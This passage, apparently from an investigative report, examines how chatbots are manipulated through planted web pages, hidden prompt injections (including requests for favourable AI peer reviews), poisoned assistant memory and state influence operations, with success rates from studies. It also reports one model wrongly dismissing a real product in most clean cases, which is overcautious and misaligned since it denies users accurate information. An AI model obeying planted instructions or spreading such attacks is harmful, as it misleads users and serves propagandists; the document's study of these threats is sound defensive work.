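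The two most resistant models failed in opposite ways on a different task. Chen and colleagues asked them to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. When three planted pages promoted a nonexistent add-on, GPT-5.4-mini recommended installing it in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the fake every time, but even when the search results contained no planted pages, it dismissed OpenClaw itself, or the option of using its add-ons, in eight of ten cases. A model that rejects this much may also deny true reports about unfamiliar subjects, which could help an operator who wants to suppress them.

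GPT-5.4-mini's low score in the main experiment should be read with some caution, because the same model helped write the planted pages and judged the answers. A Claude model checked a sample of its judgements and agreed with all of them. A larger limitation is that Chen and colleagues, like Dong and colleagues, put the planted pages directly into the search results. They measured how often a model adopts a planted claim once a search has returned it, but not how often a real search engine would return it. Neither team tested a complete commercial chatbot with its own index, ranking and spam filters.

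### The hot dog champion

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tested the whole process in February 2026. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. It claimed that competitive hot dog eating was popular among technology reporters and ranked them by their results at a made-up championship in South Dakota. Germain put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs, and filled the other places with invented people and real colleagues who had agreed to take part.

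According to Newser's *It Was Frighteningly Easy to Make AI Believe a Hot Dog Lie* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Gemini copied the text almost word for word, and suggests that Claude may have been more discerning or slower to pick up the page. A single informal test is not enough to tell which. The speed suggests that the other systems got the claim through retrieval, as with the fake wristband in CCTV's demonstration.

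Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that the companies said they already knew about the problem and were working on it. On 15 May 2026, Google amended its spam policies to make clear that they also apply to AI answers in its search engine, according to PPC Land (2026). Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google said this only clarified rules it was already enforcing, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* reports (Ticong, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic did not describe their defences against spam when asked, according to India TV News' *AI chatbots can be manipulated with fake content, Google tightens rules*.

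When Gizmodo repeated the question, Google's AI Overview no longer named Germain. It replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first offered a hypothetical ranking of other reporters and, when pressed, said that Germain's title came from a single misleading or humorous source. Gizmodo thought the companies had intervened. They may have, but Germain's exposé and the articles about it had also put accurate information online where there had been little, and that alone could have changed the answers.

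Germain had planted a second false story, about traffic police who were unusually good with hula hoops. When Scientific American's interviewer searched for it during their conversation, Google's AI Overview still presented it as true. Correcting the famous claim had evidently not fixed the underlying weakness.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article that named her the winner of a later contest, but the chatbot she targeted still named Germain. He thought this was most likely because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. This was only one attempt, but it shows how much harder the trick can become once a question has any other coverage. It also suggests that debunking a false claim can strengthen its position in search results if the assistant picks up the claim but not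 the denial.

### Other tests on the live web

In a more systematic study with similar results, researchers posted about a made-up concept on websites that AI search tools already cite, so they didn't need to build a reputation for a new site (Southern, 2026, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*). Four tools that search the English-language web cited the concept within a week, but most of the other topics the researchers tried had little success.

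Commercial examples show that the method can also work on questions people really ask. Gizmodo describes a brand of cannabis gummies that got the false claim that its products were "free from side effects" into AI answers. Answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and gold investment companies drew directly on press releases from firms that the answers ranked highly. Germain also cited a study of "best of" recommendations in which, about 44% of the time, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that listed the company first. Many of the pages on these subjects are advertising, so a void can exist even when a search returns thousands of results.

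*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, November 2026) describes a test of about 151 brands by the company Podqi. Risky shopping sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. They appeared most often for smaller brands and for questions about regional websites. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. Their creators may have built these sites to deceive shoppers directly, so the results are evidence of how chatbots handle poor sources, not of a campaign against chatbots.

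### From hot dogs to politics

Germain's test shows that a new page on a little-known site can reach several major chatbots within a day, and that they may present its claim as fact without a second source. It can't show that a planted page would displace existing reporting, because there was none on the subject. It also can't show that many people would see the result, since Gizmodo noted that Google recorded essentially no searches for the subject.

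Most political arguments are about widely covered subjects, such as who started the war in Ukraine. To change a chatbot's answer on one of these, an operator would have to get several pages into the search results and get the model to rely on them over established sources and what it learned in training. None of the experiments above shows that this is easy, and the study that Southern describes, in which attempts on most topics failed, suggests that it isn't.

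Political propaganda also includes many small, new claims, such as the capture of a village or a minister's secret villa, and these are much more like the hot dog championship. But the operator needs people to ask about such a claim. Spreading the story on social media can prompt those questions, but it may also attract journalists who will publish a correction. The best opportunity is therefore between the first rumours and the first reliable report, a period likely to be longer in languages and regions with few journalists.

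Chatbots may also handle political claims more carefully than jokes, since developers have more reason to test them on wars and elections than on hot dogs. The Volnoye answers show that this caution can be inconsistent, since the same model rejected the claim on one attempt and stated it as fact on another.

Chen and colleagues expect their findings to extend to matters of opinion, where a planted slant would be harder to detect because there is no correct answer to compare it with. They haven't tested this. A direct test on the live web would require researchers to publish false political stories where voters could find them, so most of the evidence on politics comes from audits of claims that propagandists have already published.

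## Can planted text steer summaries and an assistant's memory?

A planted page appears alongside other pages in search results, but it is the only source when a user opens it and asks an assistant for a summary. Suppose the page is the fake newspaper's story, which falsely claims that the council sold the Tolvik waterworks. The model can question that claim or attribute it to the newspaper. But the page may also contain a hidden instruction for assistants to leave out the council's denial, and a model that follows it is no longer doing what the user asked.

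Models can mistake such a line for part of their task. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, explain that many applications combine the developer's instructions with outside text and have no reliable way to separate them. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, compare this to SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a web form and the website runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model reads everything as one sequence of tokens. Its developer can mark where a web page begins and ends and train the model to ignore commands between the marks. This makes the model less likely to obey those commands, but it still might. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*,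 writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

### Instructions on the open web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of an October 2025 Common Crawl release, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for phrases typical of planted instructions. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387. Readers would have missed 87% of the instructions, because the text was invisible or in parts of the page that browsers don't display.

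Website owners wrote most of the instructions to make data-collecting programs produce nonsense, forbid them to reuse text, or expose automated visitors, rather than to persuade anyone. Only 1,521 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, for example by promoting a product or demanding a good review. Of these, 542 were requests to be cited as a source, but they all came from two websites.

The researchers then took 100 of these instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 attempts. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 attempts, or 1.6%.

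| Type of model | Followed the instruction | Pointed out the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Small, open-source | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, open-source | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large, open-source | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed-source | 0.6% | 25.1% |

Models followed planted instructions much more often when the researchers reduced pages to plain text, doing so in 3.9% of attempts overall and 8.0% for small models. Khodayari and colleagues think this is because plain text lacks the formatting that would show a passage was hidden. In six cases, a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

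These rates probably understate what a skilled attacker could achieve, since most of the instructions were crude and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. But the experiment tested models on their own, and a commercial assistant may have additional safeguards.

Google also scanned Common Crawl, and reported in April 2026 that it mostly found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, messages to keep AI agents away and harmless guidance for summaries. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but they were generally unsophisticated. Criminals have also tried the technique. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained hidden instructions for AI agents to treat it as the authoritative site and rank it first. An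 influence operation that imitates a newspaper could do the same.

### Requests hidden in academic papers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden requests for favourable reviews in manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. They used white or microscopic text, which a human reviewer would overlook but an AI system would read. The trick could work because some reviewers now use AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) cites an estimate that AI may have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for AI conferences.

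Lin found 18 such manuscripts. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request that the model recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Several used identical wording, which suggests the authors copied it from one another. The real number may be higher, because authors could hide a request in the version they submitted to a conference and delete it before publishing the paper.

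One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin doesn't find this defence convincing, because a neutral instruction that revealed the use of AI would have been enough to catch them, but all of these requests would have helped the authors.

Hidden requests can have a large effect in experiments. In one study Lin cites, planted text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes an attack in which an author tests a request on a substitute AI reviewer and keeps revising it to get higher scores. But when Lin asked a model for a negative review or critical comments, the hidden requests he tested didn't change the output. A user who asks what is wrong with an article may therefore be harder to mislead than one who asks for a summary. Lin reports no case in which a hidden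 request got a paper accepted.

### Slant without an instruction

An accurate summary of a one-sided article will also be one-sided unless the assistant adds context from elsewhere, so an operator may not need to hide anything in the article. If the summary also drops attributions such as "the ministry claims", it may be more misleading than the original.

The closest experiments involve AI agents that gather material and write up their findings. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), researchers planted false data for such agents to find. Agents given a minimal prompt included a false conclusion in their findings in 61% of runs, compared with 27% for agents instructed to be critical. Some agents discarded the data because it had not been peer-reviewed.

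The paper attributes much of this improvement to agents that never retrieved the false data, but the share of runs in which they retrieved it fell only from 91% to 77%. If agents that found the data had adopted it as often as before, false conclusions would have dropped by only about 10 percentage points, to 52%. The other 25 points must have come from agents that found the data but did not rely on it, so asking for a critical reading seems to help even after an assistant has opened a bad source.

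The planted text can also be very short. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested passages of about 13 words, of the kind anyone could post on Reddit. When one of these passages reached a report-writing system, the finished report mentioned what the passage promoted in 23% to 62% of cases, depending on the system and the method of attack. Moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements have said people are already trying this.

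A single slanted article probably has more influence on a summary of that article alone than on a research agent's report, because the agent draws on many sources. But a user who opened the article knows where the summary came from and may already distrust the publisher.

### Microsoft's "AI Recommendation Poisoning"

The main evidence that anyone outside a laboratory has targeted assistants' memory comes from Microsoft (2026). In February, its security researchers reported on 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts designed to make an assistant remember a company for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

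A link to an assistant can contain an already written prompt, which the assistant receives when somebody clicks. Some companies put such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and some links also arrived by email. The prompt asked for the article summary the user expected, but it also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future answers.

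Unlike an instruction hidden in a web page, the prompt reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so treating web pages as untrusted doesn't solve the problem. People do ask assistants to remember things, and the assistant can't easily tell that this user never read the request.

All the companies behind the prompts were real businesses, including one computer security company. Many may not have thought of the prompts as an attack, since free tools supplied the buttons ready-made and were advertised as helping websites "build presence in AI memory".

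Microsoft counted attempts but did not show that they affected later answers. It used a fictional website to show that a click could add the site to an assistant's stored memories, but it did not report how many people clicked the real links or how their assistants answered afterwards. It said that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. The count comes from email traffic, so it is also a poor guide to how common the buttons are on websites.

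### From a saved note to a later answer

The assistant keeps its own copy of a stored preference, so the preference can remain after the web page that planted it disappears or the developer blocks the site. When a later conversation begins, the software adds some or all of the saved notes to the prompt without going back to the page. The note may also no longer include its source. A company's praise for itself then looks like the user's own preference, which the assistant has good reason to respect.

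Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested each step of this process on six recent models. They planted instructions in documents such as news articles and legal filings, then checked whether the assistant saved a false memory about the user. In separate conversations without the document, they tested whether the assistant retrieved such a memory and whether the memory affected its answer.

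The success of the first step, getting the assistant to save the false memory, depended heavily on wording. When the researchers disguised the instruction as a user review, DeepSeek V4-Pro saved the false memory in 79.0% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. After they used other models to refine the text, the rates rose to 96.2%, 99.8% and 64.2%. These figures are for false memories about preferences, beliefs and behaviour, in assistants that manage their own memory.

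The later steps depended mainly on what the user asked. For GPT-5.5, the software retrieved 92% of the false memories when the new question was on a related subject, and a retrieved memory affected the answer 54% of the time. Multiplying the three rates (99.8%, 92% and 54%) gives an overall success rate of about 50%. On unrelated questions, the software retrieved 6% of the memories, and none of them affected the answer. Across the six models, the overall success rate on related questions ranged from 41% to 74%.

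These results come from carefully optimised attacks, and they depend on the memory software as well as the model. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a set-up like Claude's or Gemini's. But when Pulipaka and colleagues took 25 attacks that had succeeded in simulations and tried them on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, 24 worked on each.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) compared five memory systems that developers can add to an assistant. Planted text affected later tasks in all of them, but to very different degrees. Mem0 stored only 61% of the planted items, possibly because the model it uses to extract facts from each conversation misses some details. When the researchers planted text after the systems had already saved other material, the attack became much weaker against Letta but remained effective against three others, so a user with many existing memories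 isn't necessarily safer.

### Has a state operation used this route?

None of these field studies identifies a state influence operation. Microsoft found only businesses, and Google's categories do not include political influence. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* discusses prompt injection alongside LLM grooming but does not name an operation that has used prompt injection.

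These searches don't rule out attempts by states. Google's scan covered mainly the English-speaking web and left out most social media. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed instructions in other languages and pages that show an instruction only to AI agents. Both searches could easily have missed an instruction in Russian or Armenian.

Memory would be an attractive target because a single note can affect many answers. A false report about the capture of a village is soon out of date, but a note that the user trusts a certain news site could influence answers about the war for months. The note would mainly affect answers on related subjects, which are the ones a propagandist would want to influence. An operator could also add a ready-made summary button to an existing site with almost no effort or expense.

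The main difficulty is getting people to click. The Pravda site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024. If one visit in 20 had led to a click on such a button, and half of those clicks had planted a note, the operation would have reached about 24 accounts that month. Many of those readers would probably have sympathised with the site already.

A hidden instruction to trust a particular outlet is also clear evidence of manipulation, whereas a slanted article can pass for somebody's opinion. In the product recommendation experiment described earlier, models almost always ignored hidden instructions but were much easier to mislead with a fake institution and pages that cited it. An operator who wants to influence the general public would probably do better to plant false evidence.

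Memory poisoning seems better suited to an operation against a few chosen people, such as journalists, diplomats or election officials, who often receive documents from strangers and may ask an assistant to summarise them. One altered memory in an editor's account could matter more than 24 in ordinary readers' accounts. Such an operation would resemble phishing more than a propaganda campaign, and researchers who search the public web for planted text would be unlikely to find it.

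## What have AI developers disclosed in their threat reports?

The company that runs an assistant can see evidence that isn't on the public web, such as suspicious prompts and coordinated accounts. OpenAI has published several reports on influence operations it found this way. The reports describe in detail how propagandists use chatbots to write, but they contain almost nothing about attempts to change chatbots' answers, partly because of where OpenAI's investigators look.

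### What a developer can see

OpenAI has access to the prompts and files that people give ChatGPT and the text the model writes for them, which can reveal more than an outsider could learn without a leak. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party and against foreign politicians. One status report mentioned 300 operators in a single province. In a separate case, a user writing articles about African politics pasted in a manager's Russian-language instructions.

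Developers have a harder time tracking what happens to the text afterwards. OpenAI's investigators search for the model's output online. They found six of the seven tweets from one batch, each on a different X account, but couldn't confirm how they had got there. They also couldn't verify everything in the Chinese status reports, whose author, like the staff of the Social Design Agency (SDA), may have wanted to impress a superior.

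An operator can also take the work elsewhere when a model refuses. In mid-October 2025, the Chinese user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The campaign apparently went ahead without its help, which OpenAI learned only because the user returned at the end of the month and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on it.

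An operation can try to influence ChatGPT's answers without using a ChatGPT account. Its operators can write an article themselves, or with another company's model, and put it on a website. If the article then reaches ChatGPT through a crawler or a search, OpenAI has no user to ban. The company may have a copy of the page in its training data or a record that the assistant retrieved it, but neither would show who wrote the page or why. An investigation that starts from suspicious accounts will therefore find many operations that use AI as a tool and few that target it, regardless of how common each kind is.

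### Tool or target?

Three reports that OpenAI published in February, June and August 2026 describe a total of seven covert influence operations. The operators used ChatGPT as a tool in all seven.

| Operation | Likely origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Intended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | Several countries, including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay | Articles and comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Argentine public opinion |
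| No Bell | Russia | Articles and posts praising Russia and criticising the West | Readers in sub-Saharan Africa |
| Fish Food | Russia | Posts and business proposals for Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X | Social media users in several languages |
| "Cyber special operations" | China | Editing status reports | Dissidents and foreign politicians |
| Data Center Bandwagon | China | Comments and images about electricity prices | Americans and overseas Chinese |
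| Tech and Tariffs | China | Comments and cartoons about US policy | International opinion |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | Mostly Western social media users |

None of the seven fits the second group, in which the model or its answers are the target. The three reports also contain no count of answers changed by planted text and no finding about OpenAI's own training data. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an earlier case that follows the same pattern, in which a Russian operation used ChatGPT to write German-language political posts before a federal election.

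The absence of cases in which chatbots were the target is still some evidence, though weak, that targeting them is not yet routine, because operators also use ChatGPT for planning. The Rybar user had it translate a list of services for potential clients. According to OpenAI, the list included X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual website of "investigative journalism" about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of accounts to amplify them. Other documents from the same user outlined campaigns in Africa costing up to $600,000 a year. If influencing chatbots were a standard product, one might expect to find it on such a list. But OpenAI summarised the documents instead of publishing them in full, and one seller is too few to judge the whole trade by.

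The clearest disclosures about attempts to target AI systems are Microsoft's count of prompts meant to plant memories and Google's scan for hidden instructions. Neither company identified a state influence operation or measured how many answers had changed.

Some operations in the first group could still affect chatbots as a side effect. Many of No Bell's articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research archive, and his photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. Newspapers including South Africa's Sunday Independent published him. OpenAI doesn't discuss the possibility that a chatbot might retrieve one of his articles from the Sunday Independent. The chatbot would then be citing a real newspaper,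 and its developer couldn't block the site without also losing the paper's genuine reporting.

A network of fake news outlets could have a similar effect, because a search-connected model might mistake their agreement for confirmation. This is an inference from experiments with planted pages. *KI baut 70 erfundene Nachrichtenportale* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports that an AI company has described such a network, with about 70 invented news sites that looked independent. That case concerns the use of AI to build the sites.

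### What the Chinese cases show

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns that targeted public opinion about AI rather than trying to manipulate a model, although its conclusion is headed "AI-enabled influence operations come for AI". The first campaign blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The second attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI linked it to X accounts whose owners falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised.

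The false claims would have hurt OpenAI's reputation if many people had seen them, but OpenAI found little or no engagement with most of the posts. Nothing in the report suggests that the operators wanted the claims to appear in chatbots' answers.

The operators of the data centre campaign did study automated systems, however. They probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. In one internal document, they analysed Facebook's recommendation systems, hashtags and reporting tools to find ways to reach more people and avoid detection. This resembles generative engine optimisation, but it targeted a social media feed.

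In a more aggressive example from the February report, the Chinese law enforcement user said that operators posted abusive replies to the dissident Hui Bo on X, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies in the hope that X's automated systems would restrict his account. The operators also claimed to have created dozens of imitation accounts so that people who searched for him would find those instead. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted his account and that imitations ranked above it in a search for his name, but couldn't confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction.

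Neither report describes an attempt by Chinese operators to influence what a language model says. But an operator who has learned to crowd a person out of search results for his own name on X could try something similar with the pages that a chatbot reads (retrieval poisoning).

OpenAI might well miss such an attempt. The same user reported experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that an organisation can run on its own computers. The user also recorded more than 50,000 posts by one unit on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts received more than 300 shares or comments. Shares and comments measure how people reacted, but a crawler can collect a post that nobody has shared. OpenAI did not examine whether any of the posts had entered training data.

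### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute presents itself as an independent think tank in Tel Aviv. On 25 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely from Russia, that had been promoting the institute. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and used VPNs, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. They told the model to hide any signs that they were Russian. The resulting posts appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Some came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others came from supposedly ordinary users who did little except share its articles.

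The institute's website was much more elaborate than the posts. It listed hundreds of experts, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, found that the list included at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where she works. None of them had heard of IBI. Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, reports that Radim Polčák, vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno, had not heard of it either. Two of the listed scholars, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute existed. UNICEF denied being a partner.

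OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI says some of the 34 were misattributed, while Quiroz-Gutierrez says all of them were. The site credited an article on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, by Yunas Samad of Bradford University, to a professor at Nottingham. It credited an article on migration, by three authors from the Migration Policy Institute, to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science.

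OpenAI thinks the operators wanted to borrow the credibility of real research while obscuring where it came from. That seems right for the site as a whole, but the Howell case looks more like carelessness. One of the migration article's real authors is Kate Hooper, so someone may have looked up the wrong person with that first name. After OpenAI published its report, the site changed the credit to Hooper.

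IBI's main original product was the Burke Sovereignty Index, which scores nearly 200 countries in seven areas, including politics, the economy, the military and "cognitive sovereignty". Šlerka reports that the United States came first, followed by China, Switzerland and Russia. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation* adds that Russia had the highest military score and that Vatican City ranked above Spain.

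The index is Russian propaganda, although it ranks the United States first and Russia fourth. Fourth place is still flattering for Russia, and a ranking with Russia at the top would have been easier to dismiss. The institute also used the high US score to criticize the United States. One of its reports claimed that Donald Trump went to Beijing with the world's highest sovereignty score and then gave up some of his country's autonomy. Another described France as a safe that somebody had opened and was selling off in parts.

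OpenAI says ChatGPT did not write the articles or the country reports. Some of the text seems to have been machine-translated from a Slavic language. For example, it calls Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. OpenAI found the main part of the operation only because its users had asked ChatGPT for posts that led to it.

Other companies could then look for related activity. Brandt reports that Meta acted against Facebook and Instagram accounts after reviewing information from OpenAI. Meta also found that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real research-hosting sites. OpenAI had begun investigating the No Bell case after a lead from Meta.

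OpenAI traced the accounts to Russia but did not name an organisation behind them. Šlerka points to leaked documents showing that the SDA had planned influence operations as early as 2024. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the SDA and ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, now run several distinct campaigns alongside Doppelgänger. IBI would fit that pattern, but the resemblance is not enough to attribute it to either organisation.

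### Low reach and a denial

Most of the operation's social media posts received few views, and IBI's official accounts had few subscribers. The related Telegram channels had more, with about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale, which rates the spread of influence operations from one to six. The rating means that the operation used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences.

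View counts may understate what the operators achieved. Šlerka reports that the index and several of the institute's studies ended up in reputable media and academic texts. A reader who sees the index there may trust it more than a post from an unknown account.

IBI rejected the allegations the day after OpenAI's announcement, in a statement responding to coverage in the French newspaper Le Monde. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation* quotes the institute's claim that it works in Israel, publishes original research and maintains an open-access library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution". The institute also argued that other people's use of its name or publications doesn't prove cooperation or shared funding.

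That last argument is reasonable in principle, since anyone can promote a think tank without its knowledge. But some of the ChatGPT-written replies appeared on IBI's own Substack account, so the operators either controlled that account or supplied text to whoever did. An open library could explain why the site contained copies of other people's articles, but not why it credited them to the wrong authors. Brandt notes that the statement carried no individual's name and didn't address UNICEF's denial of a partnership.

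A handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. Some of them may not have known about the ChatGPT accounts.

### Was the institute meant for chatbots?

OpenAI doesn't say that the operation targeted chatbots. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts for other platforms, although TechRadar's headline refers to a plan to spread misinformation "on ChatGPT". The activity OpenAI found in their accounts suggests that they were trying to reach people rather than crawlers, because they replied to Substack users and asked them to follow the institute. Šlerka adds that the operators also paid for advertising on social media.

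A site like this could plausibly influence chatbots too, whether or not anybody planned it. In the product experiment by Chen and colleagues, a page from an apparent institution misled models more often when two other pages cited it. IBI looked like an institution, and the media reports and fabricated papers could have cited it. Its index also has a distinctive name, so a search for the "Burke Sovereignty Index" would at first have found little except the institute's own material. OpenAI's report and the coverage of it have since filled much of this gap.

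The copied articles would probably be less useful for this purpose, because they contain other people's research and a search engine may prefer the original publisher. But they could make the whole site look like a serious library, much as the SDA's copied encyclopedia pages would surround its altered ones. OpenAI is in a good position to check whether ChatGPT retrieved or cited the site before August, but its report gives no figure for this.

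### The "Lahme Ente" channel

The IBI case may also be connected to the Pravda network. One of the banned users generated German-language posts that appeared on the Telegram channel "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"). OpenAI says these posts routinely criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government, and called for better relations with Russia. A second user made logos for a dozen Telegram channels, including this one, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

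Katharina Bews of NDR named a "Lame Duck" account among the sources of Pravda's German site. It may be the channel that Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* names only in Czech, as "Kulhavá kachna" ("lame duck").

That seems probable, but this is only a match between a German name and a Czech translation. "Lahme Ente" is an ordinary German expression for a politician who has lost power, so more than one political channel might use it. Pravda's pages name their sources at the foot, so it should be easy to check by comparing the Telegram address on a Pravda page with the address of the channel that OpenAI identified. Neither account gives an address.

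If they are the same, text that ChatGPT wrote for a Telegram channel could have passed automatically to a Pravda site. DFRLab has found pages from the network in Common Crawl, so some of this text could also have entered the training data of other models. Propaganda written with AI would then have been fed back to AI. Some of the dozen channels also posted about IBI, so the institute's material could have reached the same sites.

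A match would be much weaker evidence of who runs the Pravda network, because the network's software copies public Telegram channels whose owners don't have to cooperate or even know. A match also wouldn't show that the ChatGPT users wanted to influence chatbots. Evidence of coordination would have to come from something else, such as a shared payment or a Pravda site that began copying the channel before the channel had an audience, as the French site did with some of its sources.

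A confirmed link would show a practical limit of banning accounts, because OpenAI can't remove ChatGPT-generated posts that a Pravda site has already copied.

### How developers have replied

OpenAI's three reports don't mention the Pravda network or LLM grooming. They deal with people who misuse the company's product, and the remedy they describe is to ban the accounts and publish the investigators' findings. These measures don't address the claim by NewsGuard and others that chatbots repeat propaganda from the web.

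Google has addressed the problem more directly by amending its spam policy, which gives it a stated reason to act against sites that target the AI answers in its search engine. The policy does not show how often such sites have succeeded. The companies' comments on Thomas Germain's hot dog test were less informative and can't be taken as replies to the reports on Russian propaganda.

Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret. An operator who learns which sites a company blocks can move to new addresses, and one who learns how a filter works can write text that evades it. But a company could publish how often its assistant cited pages from the Pravda network in a given month without revealing either. Meta already publishes comparable totals for covert networks on its platforms. It has disrupted 53 that originated in Russia, 41 in Iran and 14 in China since it began reporting.

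Brandt argues that AI companies should publish threat intelligence as routinely as social media companies do, because they can see activity that governments and other platforms may miss. The IBI investigation supports this, because a few promotional posts led OpenAI to a fake research institute. But more frequent reports about banned accounts would leave out operators who never log in. To find those operators, developers would also have to examine the web pages their models are trained on and retrieve.

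## How often do chatbots repeat planted claims, and why?

Outsiders can't see how often ChatGPT or Gemini retrieves pages from the Pravda network, but they can test how a chatbot answers questions about stories the network has spread. Since March 2025, researchers have published at least ten audits of how chatbots handle this kind of propaganda. Their results range from 4% to 86%, largely because the researchers tested different systems, asked different questions and counted different things.

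### Ten audits

The most quoted figure comes from NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. NewsGuard tested 15 of these claims, each worded in three ways, which produced 450 answers (UNITED24 Media). The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2% (The Decoder, *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*).

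NewsGuard tested claims from the network again in May. Its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24%, which includes non-responses. If the inconclusive answers in March were mostly non-responses, the comparable March figure is about 52%, and the drop was much larger than the difference between the headline figures. The claims tested in May might also have been easier.

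In July 2026 NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots on newer claims from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues audited four chatbots to check NewsGuard's original finding. They asked each chatbot 13 questions, eight times each, from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

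Other researchers, including the German broadcaster NDR and the NATO centre that studied Latvia's election, counted the sources in chatbots' answers without judging whether the answers were true. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for ISD, found sources attributed to the Russian state in 18% of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine.

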